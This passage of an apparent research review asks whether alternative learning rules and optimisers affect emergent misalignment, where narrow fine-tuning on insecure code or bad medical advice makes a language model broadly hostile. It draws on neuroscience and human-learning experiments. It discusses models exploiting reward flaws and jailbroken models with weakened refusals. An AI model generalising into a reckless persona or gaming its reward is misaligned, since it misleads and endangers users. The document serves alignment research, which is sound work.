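Less drastic changes keep backpropagation but alter what the optimiser does with the gradient. Muon splits the gradient for each table of weights into patterns of different strengths, then gives them all the same strength. If a persona pattern were nine times as strong as a medicine pattern, plain gradient descent would keep that 9 to 1 ratio, while Muon would make it 1 to 1.

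*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) analyses a linear model trained on a single example. Its formula for Muon gives the same result as plain gradient descent in the three-feature example, because one example with one output contains only one pattern. With more patterns, Muon could weaken a dominant persona relative to the details of the topic, or strengthen a faint connection to unrelated behaviour.

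They also trained two small language models from scratch, one with each optimiser, and fine-tuned both models both ways on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The table gives the perplexity after fine-tuning all the weights, divided by the perplexity beforehand.

| Original training | Fine-tuned with Muon | Fine-tuned with Adam |
|---|---|---|
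| Muon | 0.716 | 0.739 |
| Adam | 0.719 | 0.710 |

Each model did best when fine-tuned with the optimiser used in its original training. Qu and colleagues present evidence that switching optimisers disrupts knowledge from that training, and that stronger updates disrupt more of it. Adapters reduced the penalty for switching by 39% in the model originally trained with Muon and by 78% in the one originally trained with Adam.

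Perplexity is a poor measure of a model's character, but the result matters for comparing optimisers. The effect of an update rule can depend on which rule formed the model's representations, so a fair comparison would include models originally trained with each rule. Many experiments on emergent misalignment use adapters, which may hide differences between optimisers that would appear if all the weights could change.

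In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, changing the step-size schedule made little difference, even though some schedules repeatedly raised and lowered the step size, which might help training leave one solution and find another. Among runs that also had a lower training loss, the largest alignment advantage was small, and it shrank as the team collected more answers, as it would if it came mostly from chance.

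Stopping training early, by contrast, seems to avoid significant misalignment while keeping most of the trained skill. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested models at several points during training on insecure code. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment had learned on average 93% of the skill of writing insecure code, and at least 90% in five of the seven. The researchers could not inspect intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they reduced the learning rate to 3% of its usual value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

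The two findings are compatible because they control for different things. A model's success at writing insecure code can level off while its training loss continues to fall, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found that misalignment usually increases as the loss falls. Early stopping may simply end training at an earlier point on the same course. This can be useful in practice, but it doesn't show that a different schedule would change that course. A checkpoint with no significant misalignment may also have a small amount that the test missed.

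### Off-task drift and changes of character

No published study appears to have trained a language model on insecure code or bad advice without backpropagation and then tested it for emergent misalignment. The nearest work, *Aligned but Fragile* (2026), instead aims to make safety training more robust, using methods that estimate updates from random changes. It reports that simply replacing gradient-based safety training with such a method is ineffective because learning becomes slower and less stable.

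Qiu and colleagues' work bears more directly on character. They trained models to give concise answers and report that ES was less likely than reinforcement learning to exploit flaws in the reward. They attribute this to the smoothed score, which averages over many slightly different models, so a trick must work across them to score highly. This could help when cheating on a reward makes a model misaligned, but it would offer no obvious protection when the reward itself favours bad advice.

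The drift scores can't fill the gap, because KL divergence measures how much a model's answers changed but not how. A model that had become hostile could have the same score as one that had only changed its style. For example, if training makes a model sometimes replace a careful opening sentence with a reckless one, the divergence is the same as if the new sentence were equally careful but worded differently, as long as the probabilities changed in the same way.

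The random part of an ES update is also unlikely to produce a consistent new character. Over 100 steps with 30 copies, noise moves the model by about 1.8α along any direction chosen in advance, such as one that strengthens a hostile persona, while a steady push along that direction could move it by up to 100α. Noise is as likely to weaken the persona as to strengthen it, so its direct effects should roughly cancel across repeated runs. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, many answers change in related ways.

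Noise in all directions can still do harm, because a well-trained model's safeguards are already close to their best settings and most random changes will make them slightly worse. The likely result is forgetting or weaker refusals. The jailbroken models in the insecure-code experiment showed that a model's refusals can weaken without the model becoming hostile.

The useful part of the update is more likely to change a model's character. If the score rewards bad medical advice, ES should on average strengthen the same features as gradient descent on the smoothed score, including a reckless persona. Smoothing might even favour the broad solution, because in Turner and colleagues' experiment the narrow one got worse faster when they added noise. But they added noise only to small adapters and steering vectors, so the same may not hold when every weight varies.

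Varying the number of copies would separate random drift from hostility that comes from shared features. Researchers could train the same model with ES on bad advice, using 30 copies in some runs and several hundred in others, and stop each run at the same level of narrow performance. The drift should shrink as the number of copies grows, but the hostility from shared features should remain.

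## Brain-inspired learning rules in small networks

Evolution strategies don't use backpropagation, but on average they still move a model along a gradient. Learning rules from neuroscience can depart further from the gradient, because they send a different error signal to the layers below the output. Researchers have tested most of these rules only in small networks, usually trained from scratch. Backpropagation finds parameter changes that lower the training error a lot for their size, and these tests can still show whether the neuroscience rules find the same ones.

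### Replacing the backward signal

Take a network with several layers and one output. Let aₗ be the list of activities in layer l, Wₗ the table of weights from layer l to the next layer, and e the output error. Gradient descent changes the weights by

ΔWₗ = −η e gₗ₊₁ aₗᵀ

where gₗ₊₁ lists how much the output would rise if each neuron in the next layer received slightly more input. Backpropagation calculates these sensitivities from the top down:

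gₗ = Wₗᵀ gₗ₊₁

(This leaves out a factor for each neuron's response curve.) The backward step uses the same weights as the forward one, so a brain would need to keep two matching copies of them.

Feedback alignment uses a table of fixed random weights, Bₗ, for the backward step:

g̃ₗ = Bₗᵀ g̃ₗ₊₁

Direct feedback alignment is simpler still. It sends the output error straight to every layer and gives each neuron a fixed random number in place of its sensitivity. Both methods can work because the forward weights gradually align with the random feedback.

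An error-modulated Hebbian rule strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, and does so more when the error is large:

ΔWₗ = η e² aₗ₊₁ aₗᵀ

Squaring the error removes its sign, so this change is the same whether the output was too high or too low. All these rules still train the last layer with the delta rule, which uses the error's sign.

### Which layers learn the task

Bordelon and Pehlevan calculated the influence kernel of each rule for very wide networks with random starting weights. They first considered training that barely changes the internal features. In this case, every layer contributes to the kernel under backpropagation, but only the last layer does under direct feedback alignment or the Hebbian rule.

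The same is true of feedback alignment if its feedback weights are unrelated to the forward weights. If the two sets of weights start with correlation ρ, a layer k steps below the last one contributes ρᵏ times as much as it would under backpropagation. With ρ = 0.5, a layer three steps down contributes an eighth as much.

Random feedback has this effect because it gives about half the neurons in a wide layer a signal with the wrong sign. Some of the resulting weight changes raise the output and others lower it by about as much, so their effects almost cancel. These rules therefore follow backpropagation's efficient direction exactly in the last layer but, at first, hardly follow it in the layers below.

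In these networks, a rule that learns only in the last layer causes more spillover than backpropagation. With one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, and two inputs at an angle of 60°, the kernel formulas give a spillover share of 0.61 for the last layer alone and 0.47 for backpropagation. For perpendicular inputs, the shares are 0.32 and 0.16. The first layer's contribution to the kernel is a product of two overlaps, so it shrinks faster than the last layer's as the inputs become less alike.

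In a pretrained model, a rule that trains only the last layer has to build the narrow behaviour from existing features. It would rely on shared representations even more than backpropagation does, because it can't create a more specific medical feature in an earlier layer. In the three-feature example, its share would be 0.90, the same as the delta rule's.

Whether it would spread misalignment depends on whether the last layer contains a persona feature. Language models may have at most a weak one there, since Mukherjee and colleagues found that training only the last few layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice.

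Bordelon and Pehlevan also found an exact solution for a two-layer linear network whose features change during training. Gradient descent and feedback alignment both strengthened hidden features that matched the task. The Hebbian rule only made the hidden layer respond more strongly to each training example. In an already trained network, the Hebbian change would tend to amplify whatever answer the network gives.

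Feedback alignment also changed the features more when its feedback weights started out less correlated with the forward weights, even though its updates then agreed less with the true gradient. So a rule can change features a great deal even if it approximates backpropagation poorly.

### Equal accuracy, different features

*Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules* (Cao, Summerfield and Saxe, 2020) compared the features that networks learn from scratch under different learning rules. The network had one hidden layer and learned 15 properties of eight objects, such as an oak, a daisy, a robin and a salmon. The properties formed a hierarchy, with plants and animals at the top, then trees, flowers, birds and fish. The inputs did not show which objects were alike, so the network could learn this only from their properties.

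The rules varied in two ways. One setting, γ, controlled feedback from the output to the hidden layer and changed the update for the output weights W₂:

ΔW₂ ∝ (y − ŷ)(W₁x)ᵀ + γ(yyᵀ − ŷŷᵀ)W₂

Here x is the input, W₁ the first table of weights, ŷ the prediction and y the correct answer. The first term is gradient descent, and γ = −1 gives a simplified form of predictive coding. The other setting added either Hebbian learning or its opposite to the first layer. The opposite rule weakens connections between neurons that are active together.

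Many combinations reached zero training error, but only those in a region around gradient descent showed progressive differentiation, in which the network learns broad distinctions before fine ones, as children do. Much the same region produced illusory correlations, which are temporary overgeneralisations like a child's belief that worms have bones because most animals do. With strong Hebbian learning, the network learned quickly, but its hidden features no longer reflected the hierarchy.

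Illusory correlations resemble spillover, but they disappear because the training data eventually correct them. A narrow dataset of bad medical advice contains no examples that would correct hostile answers about marriage.

Cao and colleagues then ran a test closer to narrow training. They taught the network a new property of the oak, changing only the weights from the hidden layer to a new output. How much the prediction rises for another object depends on how much that object's hidden activity overlaps with the oak's.

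In a network trained by gradient descent, the new property first spread to every object. After more of the original training, it spread according to the hierarchy. With one combination of positive feedback and weak anti-Hebbian learning, close relatives such as oak and pine had opposite patterns of activity, and the new property did not follow the hierarchy even at the end of training.

The last step used the same update rule in every network, so the differences came from features the networks had learned under earlier rules. This supports the shared-representation account of narrow training, but it also means the rule used in the original training can affect later spillover.

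### The bear and the salmon

Predictive coding changes the activity of the hidden neurons before it changes any weights. During learning, the network holds its input and output at the observed values. The hidden activities xₗ then settle to reduce an energy, the total squared mismatch between each layer and the prediction from the layer below:

E = ½ Σ |xₗ₊₁ − Wₗxₗ|²

(This is the version for linear neurons.) Only then do the weights change:

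ΔWₗ = η (xₗ₊₁ − Wₗxₗ) xₗᵀ

The rule is local because each connection's update depends only on the activity of the sending neuron and the mismatch at the receiving one. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, call the general principle prospective configuration, because the activity moves to the pattern it should have after learning before the connections change.

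In one example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should stop expecting the sound and keep expecting the smell.

The model has one input, one hidden neuron and two outputs, and every weight starts at 1. Both predictions are therefore 1, but the observed sound is 0 and the observed smell is 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, backpropagation lowers the weight from the hidden neuron to the sound output to 0.8. It also lowers the weight from the input to the hidden neuron, which both predictions depend on, to 0.8. The sound prediction falls to 0.64, as it should, but the smell prediction also falls, to 0.80, although it was already correct.

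Under predictive coding, the hidden neuron first settles at ⅔, a compromise between the input and the two observed outputs. At that level the network would predict too little smell, so the smell output has a positive error of ⅓. The update lowers the shared weight slightly and raises the smell weight to compensate. The sound prediction falls to 0.85, while the smell prediction falls only to 0.97.

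Song and colleagues measure this protection with target alignment, the cosine of the angle between the output error and the change in the outputs. It is 1 if the outputs move straight towards their targets. In the bear example, one update gives about 0.87 for backpropagation and 0.99 for predictive coding.

They also measured target alignment in random linear networks with 1 to 25 layers of weights and 64 neurons per layer. With a single layer of weights, alignment was 1. In deeper networks, it dropped under backpropagation but stayed much higher under predictive coding. The drop occurs because changes in one layer interfere with changes in others. In clothing-recognition networks, predictive coding's advantage in learning speed also grew with depth.

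Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz (2026) worked out why in *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding*. Let r be the list of output errors (target minus prediction) and Dₗ the product of all the weight matrices above the layer being updated. Under backpropagation, each layer changes the outputs in proportion to DₗDₗᵀr, and the matrix DₗDₗᵀ usually changes r's direction. Predictive coding replaces r with S⁻¹r, where S is the sum of these matrices over all layers. If every layer's activity has about the same strength, the layers' contributions add up to SS⁻¹r, which equals r.

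The benefit is largest in networks that are deep or narrow, or whose weights are poorly conditioned, meaning they amplify some directions much more than others. The paper's claim that predictive coding helps "pre-trained" networks also refers to poor conditioning. The experiments for that claim used random weights with adjusted conditioning, not networks with learned concepts.

Predictive coding is not just an approximation to backpropagation. *A Study of Hidden-State Optimization Order in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) compared the two methods' updates, and their alignment stayed below 0.7 for every version of predictive coding it tested.

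### When the other answers are missing

The bear kept expecting salmon because it smelled salmon. If it hadn't, the smell output would have had no target, and settling would have produced no error there to correct. Narrow training is more like the case without the smell, because a dataset of medical questions contains no correct answers about marriage or politics.

The same small network shows what happens if the smell is missing. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, Song and colleagues leave outputs without targets free to settle. The table gives the change in the smell prediction as a share of the change in the sound prediction, for very small updates. The last column is for a bear that hears water twice as loud as expected.

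| Rule | Sound is absent | Sound is twice as loud |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Predictive coding, smell observed | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| Predictive coding, smell not observed | 0.67 | 0.40 |

Without the observation, most of the protection disappears. When the sound is absent, predictive coding disturbs the smell prediction more than backpropagation does. The hidden neuron settles at a lower activity, so the sound weight changes less and more of the correction comes from the shared weight. By the time the sound prediction has halved, the smell prediction has fallen to 0.71 under backpropagation and 0.62 under predictive coding. When the sound is too loud, the hidden activity rises instead, and predictive coding keeps a small advantage.

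Spillover in language models also differs from the bear's problem because the bear has two outputs for one input, whereas a model trained on medical questions changes its answers to other questions. Oliviers and colleagues note that standard predictive coding has no mechanism to reduce interference between training examples. In their formula, training's effect on another input still depends on how much that input's activity overlaps with the settled activity of the training input. If the overlap is the same in every layer, the error passes to the other input undistorted and in proportion to the overlap, so predictive coding would not necessarily make spillover smaller.

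Settling can create new overlap. In the three-feature example, suppose all three output weights are 1 and the medical answer should score one unit higher than it does. The features settle from (3, 1, 0) to (3.25, 1.25, 0.25), so the code feature becomes slightly active during a medical lesson. If training then changes only the output weights, the spillover share rises from 0.90 to 0.91.

Song and colleagues simulated a stronger version of this effect, in which feedback associated with one context activated that context's hidden neuron without its usual cue. The network then learned about that context too. A reckless answer might similarly activate a persona feature before any weights changed. If so, predictive coding would be a good way to infer a character from its behaviour.

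Oliviers and colleagues can remove interference between examples by multiplying each layer's update by a matrix that cancels the overlaps within a batch, the group of examples processed together. In a linear network, the output for each example in the batch then moves straight towards its target, provided the batch is no larger than the narrowest layer and the examples' activities are sufficiently distinct. An answer that is already correct doesn't change. But the correction protects only the answers to questions in the batch, so protecting other topics requires examples from them, as it did with the KL penalty in Turner and colleagues' experiment. The correction is also not local, and Oliviers and colleagues consider it biologically implausible.

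Two of Song and colleagues' experiments are more favourable to predictive coding. In one, a small network alternated between two clothing-recognition tasks, switching after every four updates. With predictive coding, the network forgot less of the task it was not practising and learned the current one better. Each update used examples from only the current task, so the rule can reduce interference between inputs in practice, even though the theory doesn't guarantee it.

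The other experiment took a model trained with backpropagation and continued training one copy with backpropagation and another with predictive coding. At regular intervals, the team reassigned the labels of five of the ten kinds of clothing, and the predictive coding copy adapted with much less error. This is close to the comparison needed for narrow training, but the data still included correctly labelled examples of the five unchanged kinds, so the network was in the same position as the bear that could still smell salmon. A simple test of narrow training would be to remove those examples from the training data and measure how well the network still recognised those five kinds.

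### Multiplicative updates

Other brain-inspired rules, like the earlier one based on Weber's law, keep the gradient but measure the size of a change differently. In *Synaptic Weight Distributions Depend on the Geometry of Plasticity*, Pogodin, Cornford and colleagues (2023) point out that most models of the brain adopt gradient descent's measure of distance without examining it. They show that the distribution of synaptic strengths can help test that choice. Most measurements have found a log-normal distribution, with many weak synapses and a few very strong ones, although one recent study found a more complicated pattern.

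In exponentiated gradient descent, each positive weight changes by a multiplication:

w ← w × exp(−η ∂L/∂w)

For a small step, an exponentiated gradient update is an ordinary gradient step multiplied by the weight w, so strong connections change more than weak ones. In *Brain-like learning with exponentiated gradients*, Cornford, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) report that this method produces log-normal weights and learns as well as gradient descent, and better when only a few inputs matter.

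In the three-feature example, the spillover share is 0.95 if the persona weight starts at 2 and the medicine weight at 1, and 0.82 if the starting values are swapped. In a pretrained model, the connections that many behaviours share may well be among the stronger ones. If so, a multiplicative rule would increase spillover.

Multiplicative rules also favour solutions that use few features. Suppose all three weights start at 0.01 and training raises the medical output by 10. The persona weight grows exponentially at three times the rate of the medicine weight, and the spillover share reaches 0.99. A rule that favours few features can therefore still change behaviour broadly, because the solution with the fewest features may be a change of character.

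Gradient descent can show the same preference if the network represents its weights differently. *Winnowing with Gradient Descent*, by Amid and Warmuth, replaces each weight w with u² and applies gradient descent to u. By the chain rule, a small step then changes w by −4ηw ∂L/∂w, which is the multiplicative rule with a different step size. Some of the apparent effect of the update rule can therefore come from how the model represents its weights.

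A multiplicative update also can't change a weight's sign. *Learning compositional functions via multiplicative weight updates* (2020) notes that this fits Dale's principle, that synapses do not switch between exciting and inhibiting. If a connection from a persona feature suppresses reckless answers, a multiplicative rule can weaken the connection but can't make it promote them. This might limit misalignment in a simple network, but in a large one many features feed the same output with different signs, so training could get the same result by strengthening some connections and weakening others.

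### Sharper solutions

Approximate-gradient rules may also lead networks to a different kind of solution. In *Beyond accuracy* (2022), Liu, Ghosh and colleagues compared exact gradient descent with three approximations that leave out parts of the gradient a brain probably couldn't compute. They used recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed their activity back into themselves. The tasks were recognising digits from a stream of pixels, producing a pattern over time, and comparing two stimuli separated by a delay.

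The approximate rules mostly reached similar training accuracy, but the gap between training and test accuracy was wider and more variable. They also tended to reach sharper solutions, where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply. The difference remained when the team stopped gradient descent early to match the test accuracy of one of the approximate rules.

To explain this, they split the approximate gradient ĝ into a part along the true gradient g and a part perpendicular to it:

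ĝ = ρg + (perpendicular part)

Here ρ is the fraction of a full gradient step that the rule takes in the true direction. For a simplified network that learns one example perfectly, the paper's theorem limits the curvature at a stable solution to 1/η for exact gradient descent and 1/(|ρ|η) for the approximate rule, where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.01 and ρ is 0.25, the limits are 100 and 400. At a solution with curvature between these limits, gradient descent would overshoot and leave, while the approximate rule can stay because its effective steps are smaller.

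A learning rule that tolerates sharp solutions could reduce spillover. Turner and colleagues' noise test suggested that when a model is trained on bad medical advice, the broad solution is less sharp than the narrow one. Such a rule might therefore stay at a narrow solution that gradient descent would leave. But the theorem allows sharper solutions without requiring them, and a larger learning rate would cancel the difference. Liu and colleagues also tested networks on new examples of the trained task, not on other tasks. A network that generalises worse within its task may simply have learned the task less well.

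More recent work found smaller differences between rules. Liu, Yang and Cueva, in *Can Biologically Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules Match BPTT for Neural Similarity?* (2025), compared trained networks with brain recordings. Networks trained with exact gradients and with biologically plausible rules had similar dynamics when their accuracy was comparable, and the architecture and starting conditions could matter more than the rule. They did not measure spillover, but a pretrained model is an unusually informative starting condition, so the choice of fine-tuning rule probably matters less there than in a network that starts from random weights.

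### From small networks to language models

Brain-inspired rules have not yet worked in networks close to the size of a modern language model. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) surveys the field and finds that the largest systems still depend on gradients or methods closely derived from them.

*A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (Perin, Anselmi and Deny, 2026) presents an automatic search for local learning rules. The digit-recognition network it used had only 784 weights and saw one row of pixels from each image. The discovered rule reached 67% accuracy, compared with 71% when backpropagation trained all three layers and 63% when it trained only the upper two. Setting the first layer from a standard statistical summary of the images, without labels, gave 68%.

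Some conclusions from small networks don't depend on size. The delta rule reuses whatever features reach the last layer, and predictive coding can't correct an error when training doesn't supply the correct answer. Bordelon and Pehlevan's theory becomes more accurate as layers get wider, but it assumes random starting weights, and they applied it mainly to simple feedforward networks.

The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over to language models. A network that learns to classify pictures of clothes has no concept of a reckless adviser, so its forgetting is weak evidence about hostility. A learning rule that starts from random weights can also build new features, while a language model already has a persona that fits the training data with little change to its weights.

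Askin and colleagues' networks for sequences of invented symbols would be a useful middle step because they are small enough to make brain-inspired rules practical. After ten steps of narrow training, they also learn a behaviour that spreads across domains. Researchers could train one network with backpropagation, then give copies of it the narrow training under different rules, stopping when all the copies perform equally well on the narrow task. If the new behaviour spread equally far in every copy, the features learned with backpropagation would explain most of its breadth. Repeating the experiment with networks trained under each rule from the start would show how much the rule matters when it also builds the features.

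## Transfer and interference in people and brains

People and other animals already know a great deal when they learn something new. In that respect, they resemble a pretrained language model more than a small network with random weights does. Nobody has shown that brains use standard backpropagation, so experiments on people and animals can help test whether the effects of learning also spread through shared representations in learners that may use a different update rule.

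In psychology, transfer occurs when earlier learning helps with a new task, and interference occurs when new learning harms something learned earlier. Interference is closer to the spillover in language models, because it changes behaviour on something the learner is no longer practising.

### Plants and seasons

In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (Holton, Braun and colleagues, 2025), 305 people learned where six invented plants grew on a ring in summer and in winter. On every trial, they marked a plant's summer location and saw the right answer, then did the same for winter. They had to memorise each summer location, but could find every winter location with one rule, a fixed rotation from the summer location, such as 120° clockwise.

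After 120 trials, six new plants appeared with no warning that the task had changed. The rule stayed the same for 103 people (the Same group), shifted by 30° for 101 (Near) and by 180° for another 101 (Far). After 120 more trials, the original plants came back. People now saw the right answers only for summer, so their winter answers showed which rule they were using.

The team measured transfer by how much winter accuracy fell when the new plants first appeared. The fall was 1.33 standard deviations smaller in the Same group than in the Far group, and 0.93 smaller in the Near group than in the Far group. To measure interference, the team estimated how likely each person was to apply the second rule to the original plants. Interference was about half a standard deviation greater in the Near group than in the Far group (d = 0.53), and this result held in both the first sample and a replication.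 The estimate leaves out the 14% of people in these two groups who never learned the second rule.

For each person, the team also trained a small linear network by gradient descent on the same sequence of plants. The Near networks applied the second rule to the original plants, and the Far networks went back to the first rule.

The influence kernel explains the networks' behaviour. Each plant has its own input unit, so training on one plant can change the response to another only through the output weights, which all the plants share. As with the oak in Cao and colleagues' network, the size of the effect depends on how much the plants' hidden activities overlap. The old and new plants used the same two-dimensional subspace in the Near networks and perpendicular subspaces in the Far networks.

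The required outputs show why. The network gives each plant's summer and winter locations as two pairs of coordinates. For two plants with the same summer location, the cosine between the correct outputs is

(1 + cos δ) / 2

where δ is the change in the rule. This is 1 for the Same group, 0.93 for Near and 0 for Far. With a shift of 180°, the summer and winter parts cancel exactly for any pair of plants. The Near networks could reuse almost everything they had learned, while the Far networks had nothing to reuse and had to build new features.

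People may also have switched rules because they saw a 30° shift as a small correction to the original rule, in which case it was sensible to apply the corrected rule to every plant. A 180° shift is more obviously a different situation. Interference in the Near group may therefore include some deliberate revision as well as overwritten memory.

### Lumpers and splitters

When the original plants returned, 38 of the 80 people analysed in the Near group mostly used the second rule, and 42 went back to the first. Holton and colleagues call the 38 "lumpers" and the 42 "splitters".

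They reproduced much of this difference with networks that learned by the same update rule but started with weights of different sizes. A network with small starting weights learns in the "rich" regime, building a few features that reflect the structure of the task. With large starting weights, it learns in the "lazy" regime and mostly keeps its initial random features, which give each plant a fairly distinct pattern of activity.

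In the table, accuracy is 1 for a perfect answer and 0 for one on the opposite side of the ring.

| Measure | Splitters | Lumpers | Lazy networks | Rich networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in winter accuracy when new plants appeared | −0.21 | −0.06 | −0.43 | −0.17 |
| Winter accuracy for a plant whose winter location was never shown | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Summer accuracy while learning the first plants | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

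Lumpers did better on anything they could work out from the rule and worse on details they had to memorise. They were also worse at remembering whether a plant had first appeared in the first or second half of the study (75.5% correct, against 90.2% for splitters). So the splitters were not simply paying less attention.

Both the rich and the lazy networks had learned both tasks, but when the original plants returned, the rich networks always used the second rule, while the lazy ones did so with a probability of only 0.20. The breadth of the change can therefore vary greatly with the representation even when the update rule is fixed, which counts against the strong update-rule account.

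The team also tried three standard ways of protecting earlier learning: replaying old examples, giving tasks separate modules, and elastic weight consolidation, which makes weights that mattered for an earlier task harder to change. None of these matched the splitters, who avoided interference but generalised poorly within a task.

The match between people and networks doesn't show which update rule the brain uses, because interference in these networks comes from the output weights, where gradient descent is the same as the local delta rule. Holton and colleagues point out that the starting weights also have no direct biological counterpart. Without brain recordings, they could not check whether lumpers had overlapping representations, and they don't know whether someone who lumps in this task would lump in another.

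The experiment also can't show how values or character change. The shared knowledge was an angle that people had learned minutes earlier, in a session of about 35 minutes. Applying the wrong angle to a plant is a much smaller change than emergent misalignment, and we can't infer from it whether someone who practised giving reckless medical advice would become hostile in the rest of their life.

### Keeping two tasks apart

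Shared structure can also slow learning when people have to keep two tasks separate. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* (2025), Menghi, Johnston and colleagues taught people to predict whether seeds would grow. One seed's growth depended on the amounts of water and light, and the other's depended on its position on a map. The tasks alternated unpredictably, and the screen showed both kinds of information each time, so people had to ignore the kind that didn't apply.

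Twenty-seven people did two tasks in which the same underlying pattern determined the answers, and another 27 did two tasks with different patterns. The researchers expected the shared pattern to help, but that group got 60% of the training answers right, compared with 67% for the other group. In a later test, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields from brain activity, gave a possible explanation. At first, in the group with the shared pattern, stimuli that corresponded across the two tasks produced similar brain activity. With practice, this reversed, and stimuli that corresponded more closely produced less similar activity. The other group seemed to separate the tasks this way from the start, though the effect was not statistically significant during training (p = 0.1). A neural network that learned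 similar tasks also needed more training to separate their representations.

Holton's participants benefited when the rules were similar because applying the old rule to the new task gave nearly correct answers. In Menghi and colleagues' experiment, learners had to stop one task from affecting the other, and feedback on both tasks gave them a reason to do so. Narrow training usually lacks such feedback.

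People sometimes separate tasks better when they practise them one at a time. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (Flesch, Nagy and colleagues, 2023) models an experiment in which participants learned which trees would grow in each of two gardens. Only the number of leaves mattered in one garden, and only the number of branches in the other. People who practised in long blocks, one garden at a time, did better in a mixed test than people who switched between gardens throughout. By contrast, networks trained by ordinary gradient descent learned both tasks perfectly when the trials were mixed, but after blocked training they applied the second garden's rule to the first.

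Flesch and colleagues made two changes to the network. The first was to mix the signal that identifies the current garden with the signal carried over from earlier trials. Suppose each contributes half. In a block, the mixed signal is 97% correct after five trials, but if the gardens alternate at random, it is only 75% correct on average. This makes mixed practice harder for the network, as it is for people.

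The other change was a Hebbian step after each gradient update. It strengthens connections between the units that signal the garden and the hidden neurons that carry information relevant to that garden, and these connections come to act as a gate. Suppose a hidden neuron receives 0.6 from the tree, and the garden units add 1 in the first garden and subtract 1 in the second. If the neuron passes on only positive input, it outputs 1.6 in the first garden and nothing in the second. Gradient descent doesn't change the connections of a silent neuron, so practice in the second garden leaves this neuron's contribution to the first intact.

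With both changes, the network matched people's performance in each kind of practice. The Hebbian step also let the network learn the tasks in sequence without forgetting, so adding a local step to gradient descent can narrow the effect of training even when the data stay the same.

But the network received an explicit signal for the garden on every trial, whereas a language model would have to find its own cue. A Hebbian step might connect bad advice to features that represent medicine, which would help to confine it. It might instead connect the advice to the chat-template tokens, which wouldn't confine it because they are present in every conversation. Flesch and colleagues' simulations can't show which would happen.

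### New tasks and old patterns of activity

Brain-computer interfaces let researchers test how existing neural activity limits learning. In *Neural constraints on learning* (2014), Sadtler, Quick and colleagues recorded 85 to 91 neural units in the motor cortex of two rhesus monkeys, where a unit is the activity picked up by one electrode. A computer translated this activity into cursor movements, and the monkeys earned rewards by steering the cursor to targets. Because the team chose the translation, they knew which patterns of activity would solve the task.

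Some motor cortex neurons tend to become active together, while others become active when their neighbours fall quiet. Ten such patterns captured most of the shared variation, so the computer first summarised the neurons' activity as ten numbers, one for each pattern, and then turned those numbers into a cursor velocity.

Once a monkey could control the cursor well, the team changed one of the stages. In some sessions, they changed how the ten patterns moved the cursor, so the monkey could regain control by using familiar patterns for different movements. In other sessions, they changed how individual neurons contributed to the ten numbers, so good control required patterns the monkey did not normally produce.

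The monkeys usually regained good control within a session when familiar patterns were enough, but usually did not when the task required new ones. When the team restored the original mapping, performance dropped briefly if the change had required only familiar patterns, as expected if the monkeys had learned something. It did not drop if the change had required new patterns.

Sadtler and colleagues checked several other explanations. The two kinds of mapping were equally hard at first, differed from the original by similar angles, and required similar changes in the tuning of individual neurons. The monkeys' hands hardly moved in either case. Sakellaridi (2019) found a similar limit in human parietal cortex, where neural activity did not adapt when none of the participant's existing mental strategies could solve the task, though longer training might have helped.

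The monkeys also made only limited use of the ten patterns. Three monkeys kept almost the same set of combinations of these patterns and linked them to different movements. New combinations would have given them better control, but the monkeys didn't develop them in the one or two hours available.

This resembles narrow training in that the learner solves a new problem by reusing something it already has. But the broad solution in Turner and colleagues' experiment fitted the medical data better than the narrow one, whereas the monkeys relied on familiar activity even though it fitted their task less well. Something other than fit must explain this.

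### Is this the brain's low-cost direction?

The experiments measured how easily the monkeys learned, but not how much their synapses changed. They therefore don't show whether the monkeys' familiar patterns correspond to a direction in which a small change of parameters lowers the error a lot.

In *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* (2021), Feulner and Clopath used a simulated version of the task to examine how much connection strengths change during learning. They trained recurrent networks to move a cursor, altered the mapping in the same two ways and trained the networks again. When every neuron received a correct error signal, the networks learned both kinds of mapping equally well. The changes in connection strength were also about the same size, whether or not the new mapping relied on familiar patterns.

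Familiar patterns gained an advantage when the error signal was noisy, when only some neurons received it or when only some connections could change. The advantage was largest when the network had to estimate the error signal by comparing its own activity with the cursor's movement. Six trials gave almost as good an estimate as 50 for mappings that used familiar patterns, but the method failed for mappings that needed new ones.

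To see why, suppose two neurons always rise and fall together. If the cursor responds to their sum, the learner can find out in a few trials whether higher activity moves it left or right. But if the cursor responds only to the difference between them, their ordinary activity never moves it, so the learner cannot discover that one neuron should become more active and the other less. In the simulations, the networks could learn such mappings when the change was made in small steps, much as monkeys can learn to produce new patterns with progressive training over several days.

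Feulner and Clopath cite contrary modelling work by Wärnberg and Kumar, in which mappings that used familiar patterns did require smaller changes in connection strength. Nobody has settled which model better describes learning in the monkeys.

It is also possible that the connections within motor cortex hardly change during these sessions. A monkey might learn to aim in a different direction, which would change the input to motor cortex and bring out familiar activity there. This would resemble adding a steering vector to a language model more than fine-tuning all its weights, because a few upstream adjustments would redirect an otherwise unchanged system. Producing familiar patterns would then require changes in only a few dimensions after all.

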